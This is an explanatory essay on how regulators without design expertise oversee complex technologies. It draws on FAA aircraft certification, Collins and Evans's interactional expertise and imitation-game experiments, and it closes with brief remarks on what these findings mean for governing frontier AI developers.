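# How regulators without design expertise can oversee complex technologies, and the limits of interactional expertise for AI governance

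## What does it mean to oversee a technology one could not build?

In most countries, a company needs a public agency's approval before it can fly passengers in a new airliner, start a reactor or sell a medicine. The agency's staff usually could not have designed what they approve. Sociologists, lawyers and economists have long studied how approval works in these cases, and people who work on AI policy are now studying it too. US aviation is a well-documented case.

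In 1990 Leroy Keith, a senior certification manager at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told an international safety seminar that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety". He said manufacturers and airlines were responsible for safe design. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, the sociologist Downer (2009) quotes the remark from a book by two FAA critics, Ralph Nader and Wesley Smith, and asks what a regulator is for if Keith was right.

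Keith's admission was not unusual. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in 1988 that FAA staff lacked the expertise to make good technological judgements, and the congressional auditor reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Yet of the 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 for which investigators identified a cause, they attributed only 12.5 per cent to the aircraft's design or systems, and 71.7 per cent to human error. These figures do not show how much credit the regulator deserves, but they make it hard to dismiss its approval as a sham.

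### Three tasks and what they demand

In approving technologies, a regulator sets standards, checks whether a particular product meets them, and decides whether to allow its use. These three tasks call for different knowledge.

To set a standard, a regulator has to know how a technology fails and what test would reveal that failure. The FAA requires engine makers to fire birds from a cannon into a running engine at 200 knots. Critics want the test run at 250 knots, the speed limit for aircraft below 10,000 feet. The FAA answers that a faster bird would make the test easier, because at 200 knots the fan blade takes the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' union doubts that anyone has proved this. According to Downer, the right speed depends on how the particular blades fracture, and specialists disagree about that too. An official who does not know how blades break has no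 grounds for choosing between the two speeds.

Checking compliance takes judgment, because rules don't fully determine how they apply to each case. Somebody has to decide whether the test resembled real service, whether the calculation covered the worst case, and whether an odd reading matters, which requires knowing the particular design well. In 1989 an internal FAA review found that staff did not know the flight management system of Boeing's 747-400 well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements or to verify that the system met the rules. The agency relied instead on designees, private engineers, often employed by the manufacturer, whom it authorises to make findings on its behalf.

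Regulators can't decide whether to permit a technology from test results alone. According to Downer, aviation insiders widely accept that a design can satisfy all the rules and pass all its tests, yet still be dangerous in the air. Regulators therefore have to know how much doubt remains among the people who understand the machine, and how much is tolerable given the harm a mistake would do. Collins and Evans (2002) observe in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so officials also have to choose which experts to believe before the experts have finished arguing.

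Refusing permission can take less knowledge than granting it. Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and points out that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its internal architecture. The order rests on legal authority, but knowing when to give it is harder than giving it.

### Missing information and missing understanding

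There is an information gap when a company has facts that the regulator does not have, and an interpretation gap when the regulator has the facts but cannot tell what they mean. Disclosure closes the information gap but can leave the interpretation gap unchanged.

COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend, is a fairly pure case of missing information. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify it when reviewing the program's use in sentencing. But the program is a statistical model that predicts only marginally better than untrained volunteers. Rost argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the maker handed it over.

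A report that was never secret is a better example of missing understanding. In the early 1980s Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board spent four years and about £4 million testing the steel flasks it used to move spent nuclear fuel by rail. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) summarises the 21 papers on the work that the engineers presented at a seminar in 1985. Much of the evidence came from dropping half-, quarter- and eighth-scale models from heights of nine and eighteen metres.

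To show how a 50-ton flask would dent, an eighth-scale model must match the flask in certain ratios. One is ρV²/E, where ρ is the density of the steel, V the impact speed and E the stiffness. If the steel is the same, this ratio matches only when the model hits the ground as fast as the flask would. Another is kV/λ, where λ is the size of the object and k measures how sensitive the steel is to the speed at which it deforms. This ratio matches only when the impact speed shrinks in proportion to the model, so no small model of the same steel can match both. At equal impact speeds, the steel in an eighth-scale model deforms eight times as fast as the steel in the real flask would, and whether this spoils the test depends on the steel. The engineers checked their steel and found the effect modest.

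Fracture depends on the absolute size of a flaw, so an intact model does not prove that the full-size flask would not crack. To assess that, engineers test the material and inspect it for flaws. Plates that buckle or tear deform less in a small model than at full size, so the model makes the flask look safer than it is. Bolts with a drain hole down the middle stretched less before they broke, which the engineers had not expected. They concluded that, for this flask, none of these effects mattered much in models down to an eighth of full size, and a full-scale drop in March 1984 matched the predictions. An official with all 21 papers and no experience of impact testing could copy that conclusion but could not check it, and would not know to ask about drain holes in the next design.

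The public mostly remembers the film of the board's July 1984 test. A locomotive ran into a flask at 100 miles per hour, and the flask lost 0.29 psi of its initial 100 psi of pressure, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train* describes the wagon as lying on its side diagonally across the track, with its wheel assemblies detached, on a siding without buffer-stops. Few viewers could have said whether that arrangement made the blow harder or softer.

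People who have studied the crash do not agree about it either. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, cite it as a spectacle that too many witnesses did not know how to interpret. Downer, drawing on earlier work by Collins, calls it a very convincing demonstration that was, in retrospect, highly questionable. Tso and colleagues treat it as a realistic simulation of a very severe accident, though Tso's firm, Arup, had worked on the original programme. An outsider who wants to know what the crash proved therefore has to decide whom to believe.

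A company can also exploit both gaps at once, because a regulator that cannot interpret the evidence it has received will struggle to notice what is missing. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Quebec AI institute Mila, warns that a regulated firm may overwhelm its regulator with complex material or hand over only the evidence it chooses.

### What practitioners know and what others can pick up

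Much of what the official in the flask example lacks is tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners have not written down or cannot write down. A baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, but no recipe fully conveys that feel.

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. A baker has it, as does an engineer who can design a turbine blade or a researcher who can train a large AI model. A 2008 American Scientist review of a book by Collins and Evans defines it as having enough skill and tacit knowledge to take full part in the activity.

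Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to do the work. People gain it through long contact with practitioners. Someone who has managed a bakery for fifteen years without making a loaf might know what the bakers mean when they call a flour weak, and be able to tell a serious complaint about the oven from a grumble, but she could not do the baking herself. Collins and Evans give the examples of sports coaches who never played and journalists who specialise in a science. They propose that a person can understand a practice through talk alone, well enough to make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. They have tested the idea in experiments, and they call its strongest version a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

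Reading a field's papers is no substitute for spending time with its specialists. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that linked his early claimed detections of gravitational waves to gamma-ray bursts. Specialists in gravitational waves ignored it. A newcomer could have learned that they gave it no credit only by spending time among them, not by reading the paper.

Specialists like these form a core set when they take an active part in settling a technical question. Collins and Evans estimate that a core set contains perhaps a dozen scientists or half a dozen research teams. The question reaches closure when its members have, for practical purposes, stopped disagreeing, though closure is not proof and a few dissenters may hold out. Epidemiologists were convinced that smoking causes lung cancer long before the courts accepted it, and outsiders could not tell the work of scientists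 paid by tobacco companies from independent work. But Downer writes that anyone familiar with the daily life of epidemiology in the 1970s would have known where the field stood.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law whose criticism Downer reports, does not accept that there is a core set to find, because the central question in policy disputes is usually what counts as relevant knowledge. If she is right, an official who begins by listing the real experts may already have taken a side in the dispute.

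### The two claims

Downer uses these ideas to explain how the FAA can oversee aircraft. Its staff lack contributory expertise in aircraft design, but they work closely enough with the engineers to learn about their doubts, opinions and reputations, and so can judge the people who vouch for the aircraft. The general claim is that conversational fluency and trusted contacts are enough to make informed judgements about a technology one could not build.

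Collins and Evans, who invented the concept of interactional expertise, are more careful about what counts as "enough". Collins once argued at length with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, about sources of noise in the detectors. He argued competently, but concluded that his fluency gave him no part in the decision. Barish had to act on his own judgement and answer for it. Collins allowed that interactional expertise might matter more if the public were at risk, as in an imagined world where gravitational waves and overhead power lines together caused cancer. Even there, Collins and Evans would not expect the physicists to change their minds about whether anyone had detected the waves. The physicists might report their uncertainty differently, though, since a doubt too small to justify more physics research could still be large enough to justify protecting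 people.

Regulators routinely work in that second kind of situation. The law gives them the right to decide. They need an honest account of how sure the specialists are, and they need enough fluency in the subject to recognise when they are not getting one.

Whether all this also applies to advanced AI is a further question, and Downer did not claim that it does. His evidence comes from aircraft, with a few remarks from regulators of defence equipment and oil. The question matters now because of who has the expertise. Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to von Knebel, the expertise needed to govern their technology is almost entirely inside these firms, which are the ones governments would regulate. This is a policy analyst's assessment, not a survey finding. Rost describes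 a related dependence. Under their voluntary safety commitments, the developers choose the standards, run the tests and interpret the results. Rost's comparison rests on a single analyst's ratings, and it cannot separate the effect of very capable models from that of weak institutions.

The concentration of expertise does not by itself defeat the claim, because aircraft makers also know far more about their products than the FAA does. For the aviation arrangement to work elsewhere, practitioners must be willing to tell an official what they think, and they must understand their own product well enough for their opinion to be useful. The second condition is less certain for AI. Burrell, whose analysis of algorithms Rost builds on, distinguished the technical illiteracy of outsiders from an opacity that machine learning itself produces at scale. Long conversation with practitioners can reduce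 an official's technical illiteracy but cannot provide an understanding that the practitioners themselves lack.

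## What is interactional expertise, and how has it been tested?

The idea of interactional expertise owes much to the sociologist Harry Collins's long acquaintance with gravitational-wave physicists. He first interviewed them in 1972, when they were arguing over Weber's claimed detections. In the mid-1990s he began going to almost every conference and workshop in the field, and over the next ten years he spent more time with its physicists than with any other group, including other sociologists. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls talking physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner and doing "a pretty good job of it", but he could not do a calculation, help to build the apparatus or contribute to a paper.

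Collins's argument with Barish in 2000 about noise in the LIGO detectors illustrates his ability to discuss technical questions. LIGO planned instruments four kilometres long and had a 40-metre prototype. Collins defended the view of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, that the team needed more basic research on noise before it could build the large machines with confidence. Barish answered that the team had already reduced the prototype's noise to the level LIGO needed. He said that only engineering remained, because an instrument a hundred times longer would be a hundred times more sensitive with the same noise.

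At this point in the transcript, part of which Collins and Evans reprint, Collins invites readers to stop and work out what he said next. If they can't, he tells them, they have less interactional expertise than he had, however clear they found his explanation. His next question was whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, a way of building up the laser light inside the instrument. It had not, but the large detectors would need it because a longer instrument takes more light to fill. Collins then asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, though he regarded that sort of noise as boring, hard work rather than a fundamental obstacle.

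Collins knew which assumption to question, whereas someone who had only read a good popular account might have understood Barish fully but been unable to reply.

### From a sociologist's tool to a general claim

Collins and Robert Evans first used the term "interactional expertise" in print in their 2002 "Third Wave" paper, where it played a small part. They wanted sociologists of science to study expertise instead of truth, and they defined it as "enough expertise to interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis". That level of expertise is enough to write a good book about physicists, but judging their technical claims is much harder. Collins and Evans now reject the early definition as a guide to what they meant.

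The stronger claim came from a dispute about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent because they had no bodies with which to experience the world as people do. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth and yet spoke fluently. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, separated two questions that the dispute had treated as one. A community's language depends on the bodies of its members, but an individual can learn that language without having such a body.

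The language of tennis exists only because people play tennis, but someone who has never played can learn it from players and come to understand the game. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle. They use "understanding" narrowly, to mean what a person shows by answering questions and making judgements. It doesn't include physical skills such as serving, which can't be learned through conversation.

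In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans put the principle in its strongest form. Their strong interactional hypothesis holds that no test using language alone could distinguish a person with the fullest possible interactional expertise from a practitioner. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, gives the example of someone blind and in a wheelchair since birth who, by talking at length with tennis players, could in principle understand tennis as well as someone who had played all their life. He and Evans have since softened the example, because some conditions present at birth affect how the brain develops, and a person whose brain developed differently might miss something that no amount of talk could supply.

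Collins also argues from the way large projects divide their labour. A gravitational-wave physicist practises one or two narrow specialties, such as designing the suspension for a mirror, and knows the rest of the field through talking with colleagues. Without that talk, the specialists could not fit their work together. So an outsider who has learned to talk about the field as they do, but practises no specialty, is, Collins says, "not much worse off than the novice", who will only ever master one specialty out of many. The argument explains why committees of experts can decide matters that most of their members have never worked on. It is less convincing about the outsider, because the physicists on such a committee share a training in physics as well as a vocabulary.

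### The imitation game

To find out whether people really have this fluency, Collins and Evans adapted the parlour game that gave Alan Turing his test for machine intelligence. In the parlour game a man pretends to be a woman, or the reverse, and a judge who can see neither of them questions him and a real woman. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, describe how the research version worked when Collins and Evans used it with blind and sighted people:

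1. The researchers seat three people apart. The judge and one of the others belong to the group whose expertise is in question, and the third person is a pretender from outside it.
2. The judge makes up questions that a member of the group should be able to answer and an outsider should not, and sends them to both by text message. Judges typically ask six to eight.
3. The member answers honestly, and the pretender answers as a member would.
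4. The judge compares the answers, decides which came from the pretender, and records a level of confidence and the reasons.

A single game is weak evidence, so the researchers compare two kinds of pretender. Blind people spend their lives among sighted people and hear them talk about what they see, while most sighted people have little contact with blind people. If immersion in talk produces understanding, judges should do no better than guessing when a blind person pretends to be sighted, but should easily catch a sighted person who pretends to be blind.

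The first experiments, which began in 2004, dealt with colour-blindness and perfect pitch. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers as reporting that judges could not tell colour-blind people from people who see colour, and attributing this to a lifetime's immersion in the language of colour. By the same reasoning, judges should be able to identify people without perfect pitch, because those people are the majority and seldom live among people who have it. Collins, Evans and two colleagues reported in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) the general result that, in conversation, people well socialised in a group's language were indistinguishable from its full members, but people poorly socialised in it were not.

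The test with blind people followed in 2007. Collins and Evans say they did not really believe the strong hypothesis at the time and were looking for where it would fail, but it did not fail in this test. Collins reports success rates of 86 per cent for blind people passing as sighted and 13 per cent for sighted people passing as blind. All these experiments had few participants.

The main evidence for a technical field is Collins's own performance. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and an intermediary emailed them to Collins and another physicist so that neither respondent's email address showed. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they could not tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. *Nature* reported this under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects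 to the headline because he was demonstrating an understanding he had, not playing a hoax.

The rules of the test helped Collins. He and Evans say that to make it work they had to ban mathematical questions, avoid personal ones (such as who supervised your doctorate), edit out obvious signs of style, and tell the judges to attend to the substance. Collins was also compared with only one physicist, so uninspired answers from that physicist would have helped him as much as good answers of his own. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objected to the ban on mathematics. Collins and Evans defended it by saying that physicists do no mathematics in meetings or when refereeing papers. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who assured him that mathematics was central to his work.

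The American Scientist review of the book raised a different objection, which bears on the other tests: Collins and Evans treat ordinary capacities, such as seeing colours, as contributory expertise. If that is a mistake, a colour-blind person who talks convincingly about red and green has shown a command of everyday English, and the result is weak evidence about whether an official could learn to talk about turbine blades. Collins and Evans would answer that both are cases of learning about a practice through talk, and that a skill doesn't have to be rare to count as a skill. But everyone hears about colour from infancy, while an official may start learning about turbine blades at thirty, and only for part of the working week.

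A European grant of about €2.26 million then paid for larger versions of the game between 2011 and 2016. Collins describes series of some 200 games in various countries on topics such as religion and sexuality. The games measured how well social groups understand one another and added little about technical fields.

### A second test, ten years on

By 2015 Collins was going to about one gravitational-wave meeting a year, and he suspected that his expertise had faded. A physics professor at Cardiff wrote eight new questions for him. One was about what noise a detector would avoid if it were underground and cooled. Another was about how a laser ten times as powerful would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies.

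This time nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers graded all 72 answers in random order, scoring each from one ("does not know GW physics") to four ("knows GW physics"). Total scores could range from 8 to 32.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
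|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers or astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists gave Collins nearly as many points as they gave one another. The astronomers, who had spent years in the same building as the gravitational-wave group, scored only a little above the social scientists.

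Collins learned more about his decline from marking the physicists' answers than from the marks he received. He had marked the physicists down on the question about building underground because he was sure they were wrong, but he later found that his own answer was out of date. He had thought that the trouble came mainly from wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors, and that a shallow tunnel would solve it. Physicists had believed this ten years earlier, but had since found that the effect of wind was small. They worried instead about tiny seismic ripples in the ground, which a detector can escape only at much greater depth. Collins hadn't heard about the change because he was no longer spending time around the physicists.

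A short conversation could have corrected him on that point. Collins found another loss harder to repair. Physicists judge each other's claims partly by knowing who is careful, who is stubborn and who has a stake in the result. Collins calls this knowledge domain-specific discrimination. It let them ignore Weber's 1996 paper without reading it, whereas a physics preprint server's screening software easily passed the same paper in 2015. When LIGO picked up its first gravitational wave that September, Collins saved 104 emails from the first two days, sent by 45 people. He roughly knew 20 of them, and reckons he would have known about 40 a few years before. He asked one physicist about an argument he found very weird, and the physicist agreed, "although perhaps not so weird considering it was from" the person in question. Collins did not know the person, so he could not tell how much to discount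 the argument. He says it takes years to get to know a community's competence and biases.

This matters a good deal for officials who have to judge whom to trust. An official who moves to another post, or spends a few years on other work, could keep most of the vocabulary but lose the ability to judge people. They would have no sign of the loss, just as Collins had none when he felt sure of his answer about the wind.

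### A test by other researchers

Arsal and colleagues, mostly psychologists, adapted the game to their own methods. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and to describe their thoughts aloud. Each person did this twice, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Judges then read or listened to the 32 descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The judges included 46 blind people, 136 sighted people with little contact with blind people, and 39 sighted orientation-and-mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around and had an average of 13 years' experience.

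The researchers measured each group's success with a statistic called *d′*, which compares how often judges accept genuine accounts with how often they accept false ones, and is zero for pure guessing. Blind judges scored 0.94 at picking out sighted people pretending to be blind, and ordinary sighted judges scored 0.44. Those scores correspond to about 68 and 59 per cent of answers correct for a judge who favours neither answer.

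The reverse case went against the earlier result, because sighted judges could tell when blind people were pretending to be sighted (*d′* = 0.67). Arsal and colleagues suggest that people who have never seen may be unable to describe what seeing is like, however much they have heard about it, which is close to Dreyfus's view. Their judges could not ask follow-up questions, which should have made pretending easier. Still, the experiment had only eight people in each group and one scripted task, so it does not refute the strong hypothesis. Collins and Evans point out that refuting it would be hard. Anyone who fails the test must have had every chance to learn the language, and anyone who passes must have learned it from talk alone. Researchers can rarely show either. A listener cannot pick up parts of a practice that practitioners never talk about, and sighted people, for example, seldom discuss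 how they cross a road.

The mobility specialists are the participants in these experiments who most resemble professional overseers. They hold master's degrees in the subject and work with blind people for a living. They scored 0.68 at spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind, which was not statistically significantly different from the score of ordinary sighted judges (p = 0.076). A larger sample of specialists might have shown a significant difference, but 13 years of professional contact had not given them a clear advantage over undergraduates from a psychology participant pool. Judges as a whole also tended to accept accounts as genuine, which would be a weakness in an inspector.

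### Experience from a neighbouring field

Many regulators recruit people who have built a different technology from the one they now regulate. Collins and Evans call this background referred expertise, meaning experience of one kind of technical work applied to judging or managing another. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) gives the example of astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave community before the first detection. They learned to discuss the new physics and represented their old field in that community, but did not continue to practise their old expertise there.

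In a 2007 paper, Collins and Sanders discussed the managers of large physics projects. These managers have to choose which technologies to pursue, and choose well enough to keep the respect of the scientists under them, though they generally make no day-to-day technical contribution. Collins held that they relied mainly on interactional expertise. In 2015 he and Evans were less sure. They could not say whether a project manager is a fluent outsider or a practitioner drawing on experience from elsewhere, and added that the difference did not seem to matter very much.

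An agency hiring inspectors needs to know whether managers succeed through fluency or because they once built something similar. If it is fluency, the agency can hire bright generalists and give them years among the engineers; otherwise it has to hire engineers. The reviewer in Physics World firmly took the second view. He would rather have a physicist from another field referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game, because the physicist knows how to handle data, instruments and mathematics. He complained that Collins and Evans had left referred expertise undeveloped and were generalising from a single case.

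The 2015 test gives him only partial support. The astronomers had exactly the background he describes, and the specialists found their answers barely convincing. The best of the three told Collins that he or she had relied on seminars, semi-popular articles and papers read "as a member of peer review and policy committees", so this person already evaluated work in physics. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to do some marking. One separated the specialists from everybody else, including Collins, by six or seven points, while the other's marks were close to random. However, the questions asked for explanations, and an astronomer's training might be useful for finding a mistake in a calculation, which nobody was asked to do. The safest reading is that an inspector does not learn a new field's language just by having experience in a neighbouring one, or gain the neighbouring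 field's skills by becoming fluent in the new field's language.

### Disputes over who counts as an expert

All these tests depend on someone already knowing who the experts are, since experts write the questions and judge the answers. Jasanoff's objection that the choice of relevant experts is often itself in dispute therefore applies to the method as well as the theory. Collins and Evans reply by dividing a public controversy into a technical phase and a political phase. Citizens' interests and values belong in the political phase. In the technical phase, only people with the relevant expertise should take part, and nobody should defend a scientific finding by pointing to its political consequences. This reply addresses the problem of people who want a finding to be true because it suits them. It is less useful when the dispute is about which technical question to ask, because an official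 who settles that question is making a partly political decision.

Brian Wynne, another sociologist of science, studied sheep farmers in northern England whose land received fallout from Chernobyl. Government scientists understood radioactivity but knew little about how sheep graze. Collins and Evans agree that the farmers should have been heard. In their terms, the farmers had contributory expertise in sheep, and the scientists lacked the interactional expertise to understand what they said. They disagree with Wynne about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. He held that parents who feared a link with autism were right to demand more research. Collins and Evans answer that money for research is scarce, and that there was no more evidence against the vaccine than against anything else. They say a parent who has watched a child fall ill after an injection has a stake in the question and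 a vivid experience, but no way to tell which papers the specialists take seriously.

In 2014, Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy proposed widening the concept by returning to the 2002 definition and counting anyone who can talk interestingly and productively with practitioners as an interactional expert. They hoped this would make science, and decisions about it, better and more democratic. CoLab, a research group at the University of Waterloo, likewise values the concept in *Interactional Expertise* because it could legitimise the knowledge of people whom others would not regard as experts. Plaisance and Kennedy still require interactional experts to know the key concepts and speak the language. Collins and Evans ask how anyone can tell who meets that requirement, given that anti-vaccine campaigners are quite sure they qualify.

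Collins and Evans warn of "interactional expertise lite", in which people claim interactional expertise and nobody checks. They suggest asking how long a person has spent in conversation with the core specialists, whether and where the person would fail an imitation game, and whether the person can recognize credible papers without help. They also want a definition that sometimes excludes people. Classroom teaching is not enough, because it does not convey the current state of opinion at the frontier of research. Past distinction is not enough either. The scientists Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis contributed to President Thabo Mbeki's decision to withhold antiretroviral drugs from pregnant women in South Africa, and Collins and Evans say the two scientists' expertise was out of date.

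An agency could ask its own staff these questions. An inspector who has read the files, taken the course and met the company's engineers four times a year would answer most of them poorly.

### Judging an expert who has something to hide

In the original gravitational-wave test, Collins answered questions and physicists judged his answers. A regulator has the judge's job. In Downer's account of the FAA, officials must be able to tell whether to believe an engineer's assurances, and passing for an engineer doesn't prove that they can.

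Collins's marking in 2015 comes closer. Although his expertise had already faded, his marks separated the gravitational-wave physicists by at least ten points from every other group he marked, apart from himself. The two social scientists with no background in the subject marked everyone about the same. Fluency therefore helps a person recognise who knows a subject, but the people Collins caught out did not know it. An engineer who conceals a fault in an aircraft does know the subject, so he would pass any imitation game without pretending, and his fluency would make the omission harder to notice. Honest mistakes raise the same difficulty, since an engineer who makes one still talks like an engineer.

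None of the experiments described here used regulators or inspectors as judges, and none planted an error or omission in a practitioner's answers to see who would find it. In a simple experiment, researchers could give inspectors, working engineers and laypeople the same safety arguments, with an important test result removed from some of the arguments, and count how many people in each group ask for it.

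Collins's argument with Barish is at least an example of a fluent outsider getting an expert to make a useful admission, that a new configuration might bring new noise. But Collins based his case on Spero's, and went on to quote LIGO's previous director, Robbie Vogt, who had said that unexpected noise turned up whenever anyone changed the configuration. Collins knew enough physics to understand their doubts and put them to the man in charge, but he relied on two insiders having those doubts first and being willing to talk.

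## How does the US aviation regulator approve aircraft it could not design?

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of airliner, the FAA must issue a type certificate, its finding that the design meets federal airworthiness rules. Manufacturers usually need about five years to earn one. Downer begins his account of the process with one small part of it, a test in which engine makers fire birds into a running engine. The test looks like one that anybody could apply.

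### Choosing the worst bird

Manufacturers can't destroy an unlimited number of engines in testing, so the FAA wants each test to reproduce the worst bird collision an engine might suffer. Its rules specify the mass, number and speed of the birds, and require the impact to be where the engine is most vulnerable.

To find that place, engineers have to decide which kind of damage matters most. They call this the critical impact parameter, and in most modern airliner engines it is the stress on the leading edge of a fan blade. FAA guidance from 2001 lists other possibilities. If the blades have supports part of the way along, a bird could bend the blades until the supports slide over one another. A wide blade without supports might twist in its mounting and strike the blade behind it.

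The choices also depend on one another. A heavier or faster bird changes the slice each blade cuts from it, which can move the greatest stress from the blade's leading edge to its root. Engineers therefore cannot identify the most vulnerable point before choosing a speed, because that point may change with the speed.

For this reason, the pilots' union and the FAA could disagree about the 200-knot rule without either being careless. Both wanted a harsh test but disagreed about which speed would be harshest. Aircraft fly at about 200 knots during take-off and landing, when they hit most birds, but the union pointed out that airliners were flying faster and faster at low altitude, even above the 250-knot limit.

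Downer writes that ornithologists have to work with statisticians, materials scientists and system engineers to settle such matters, and that they end up with compromises and best guesses. He infers that the FAA would be badly placed to judge an aircraft even with unlimited money, because its staff are not close enough to the engineering to know which guesses are sound. The bird test is good evidence that an official needs judgement as well as a rulebook, but weaker evidence that a government could never hire people with that judgement.

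### What testing can prove

Even with better judgement about birds, tests could not run long enough to show that a system is as reliable as the FAA wants. The FAA wants each safety-critical system to average a billion flight hours between failures. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) cites a calculation by the computer scientist John Rushby that a single system would need more than 114,000 years to complete a billion hours.

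Even that run would not prove the point with the 95 per cent confidence that statisticians usually want. Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If a test of n hours produces no failures, engineers can rule out any rate that would have given such a run less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, which makes it about 3/n. To bring that bound down to one failure in a billion hours, the test would have to last about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years, and any failure would lengthen the test further.

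Engineers get around the arithmetic with redundancy, which means fitting more of a component than the aircraft needs so that it can survive losing one. If an engine has one chance in 10,000 of failing in a given hour, engineers can confirm that rate with about 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten engines could run in about four months. If two such engines fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. Engineers calculate this figure from the rate for a single engine instead of measuring it in a test.

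The multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent. But a flock of birds can disable both engines, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. Suppose that one in a hundred engine failures comes from a cause that disables both engines at once. The aircraft then loses both about once in a million hours, a hundred times the rate calculated by multiplying. To prove that shared failures are rarer than that, engineers would need the very long tests they had hoped to avoid.

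No one can list every way in which a test differs from real flight. Engine testers use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but they can only correct for differences that someone has thought of. *Aircraft Certification* (Mead, 1993), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes a fatal omission. In May 1991 a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand, killing 223 people, after a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, deployed in flight. Thai investigators concluded that the designers and certifiers had not used flight or wind-tunnel tests to check what would happen if a reverser deployed at high speed. The American representative on the investigation told GAO that he thought the FAA had added little value in this case.

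A certificate therefore depends on somebody's opinion that the tests and models have left out nothing important. Rushby, whom Downer quotes, says that since engineers cannot measure "how well we've done", they look at "how hard we tried".

### Delegating to the manufacturer's engineers

The FAA gets most of those opinions from people who work on the aircraft. Congress first authorised the use of designees in the 1920s, and the most important for new designs are the designated engineering representatives. *Type Certification and Rule Making*, a chapter of a 1980 National Academies report by a committee set up after a DC-10 crash killed 273 people in 1979, describes them as usually senior engineers with 15 to 20 years' experience, many of them supervisors. The manufacturer nominated and paid them, but the FAA checked their qualifications and character before appointing them. When they worked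 for the agency, they had to follow the same requirements and procedures as its employees. The committee found that engineers wanted the job because it earned them their colleagues' respect.

The FAA also supervises designees and can dismiss them. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004), most appointments lasted a year, and FAA staff in aircraft certification had to watch each designee at work at least annually. The agency could end an appointment for poor performance, for too little activity, or because it had no one available to supervise the designee.

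The workload explains much of the delegation. Boeing expected about 4,000 engineers to work on the 767 at the peak of its design, while an FAA team for a new airliner had 20 to 30 professionals, most of whom had other duties. Lockheed estimated that certifying a wide-body aircraft meant submitting about 300,000 drawings and changes, 2,000 engineering reports and about 1,500 letters. The committee found that FAA staff gave only a cursory review to most of the reports and calculations they received.

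Delegation then grew much faster than the agency. Mead testified that between 1980 and 1992 the number of designees working on new transport aircraft rose from 299 to 1,287, while the number of FAA engineers and test pilots who certified those designs rose from 89 to 117. The ratio therefore went from about three designees per FAA employee to eleven. Downer reports ratios above thirty to one in some sections that dealt with the most complex systems. FAA staff estimated that they had delegated 70 to 75 per cent of certification activities in the early 1980s, and an internal study put the figure at 95 per cent for Boeing's 747-400, which the agency certified in 1989.

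By 2004 there were 2,725 designated engineering representatives, according to GAO's breakdown, not approximately 13,400 as Downer's paper states. The larger figure is the total for individual designees of every kind, including 4,945 doctors who examine pilots and 1,140 people who test them. GAO's 2004 statement that designees performed more than 90 per cent of certification activities also covers all of these programmes, so it cannot show whether delegation in aircraft design had risen or fallen since 1993.

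The tasks the FAA gave up are more informative than the percentage of activities it delegated, because a percentage counts a routine calculation the same as a decisive one. In 1980 the FAA still kept for itself the approval of all test proposals and all analyses of what would happen if a system failed. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993), the report behind Mead's testimony, found that FAA staff no longer carried out such critical activities. For the 747-400, the share of test plans they delegated was highest in the branches responsible for the newest technology, advanced computer systems, at an estimated 75 to 95 per cent, and lowest in familiar fields such as aircraft structures.

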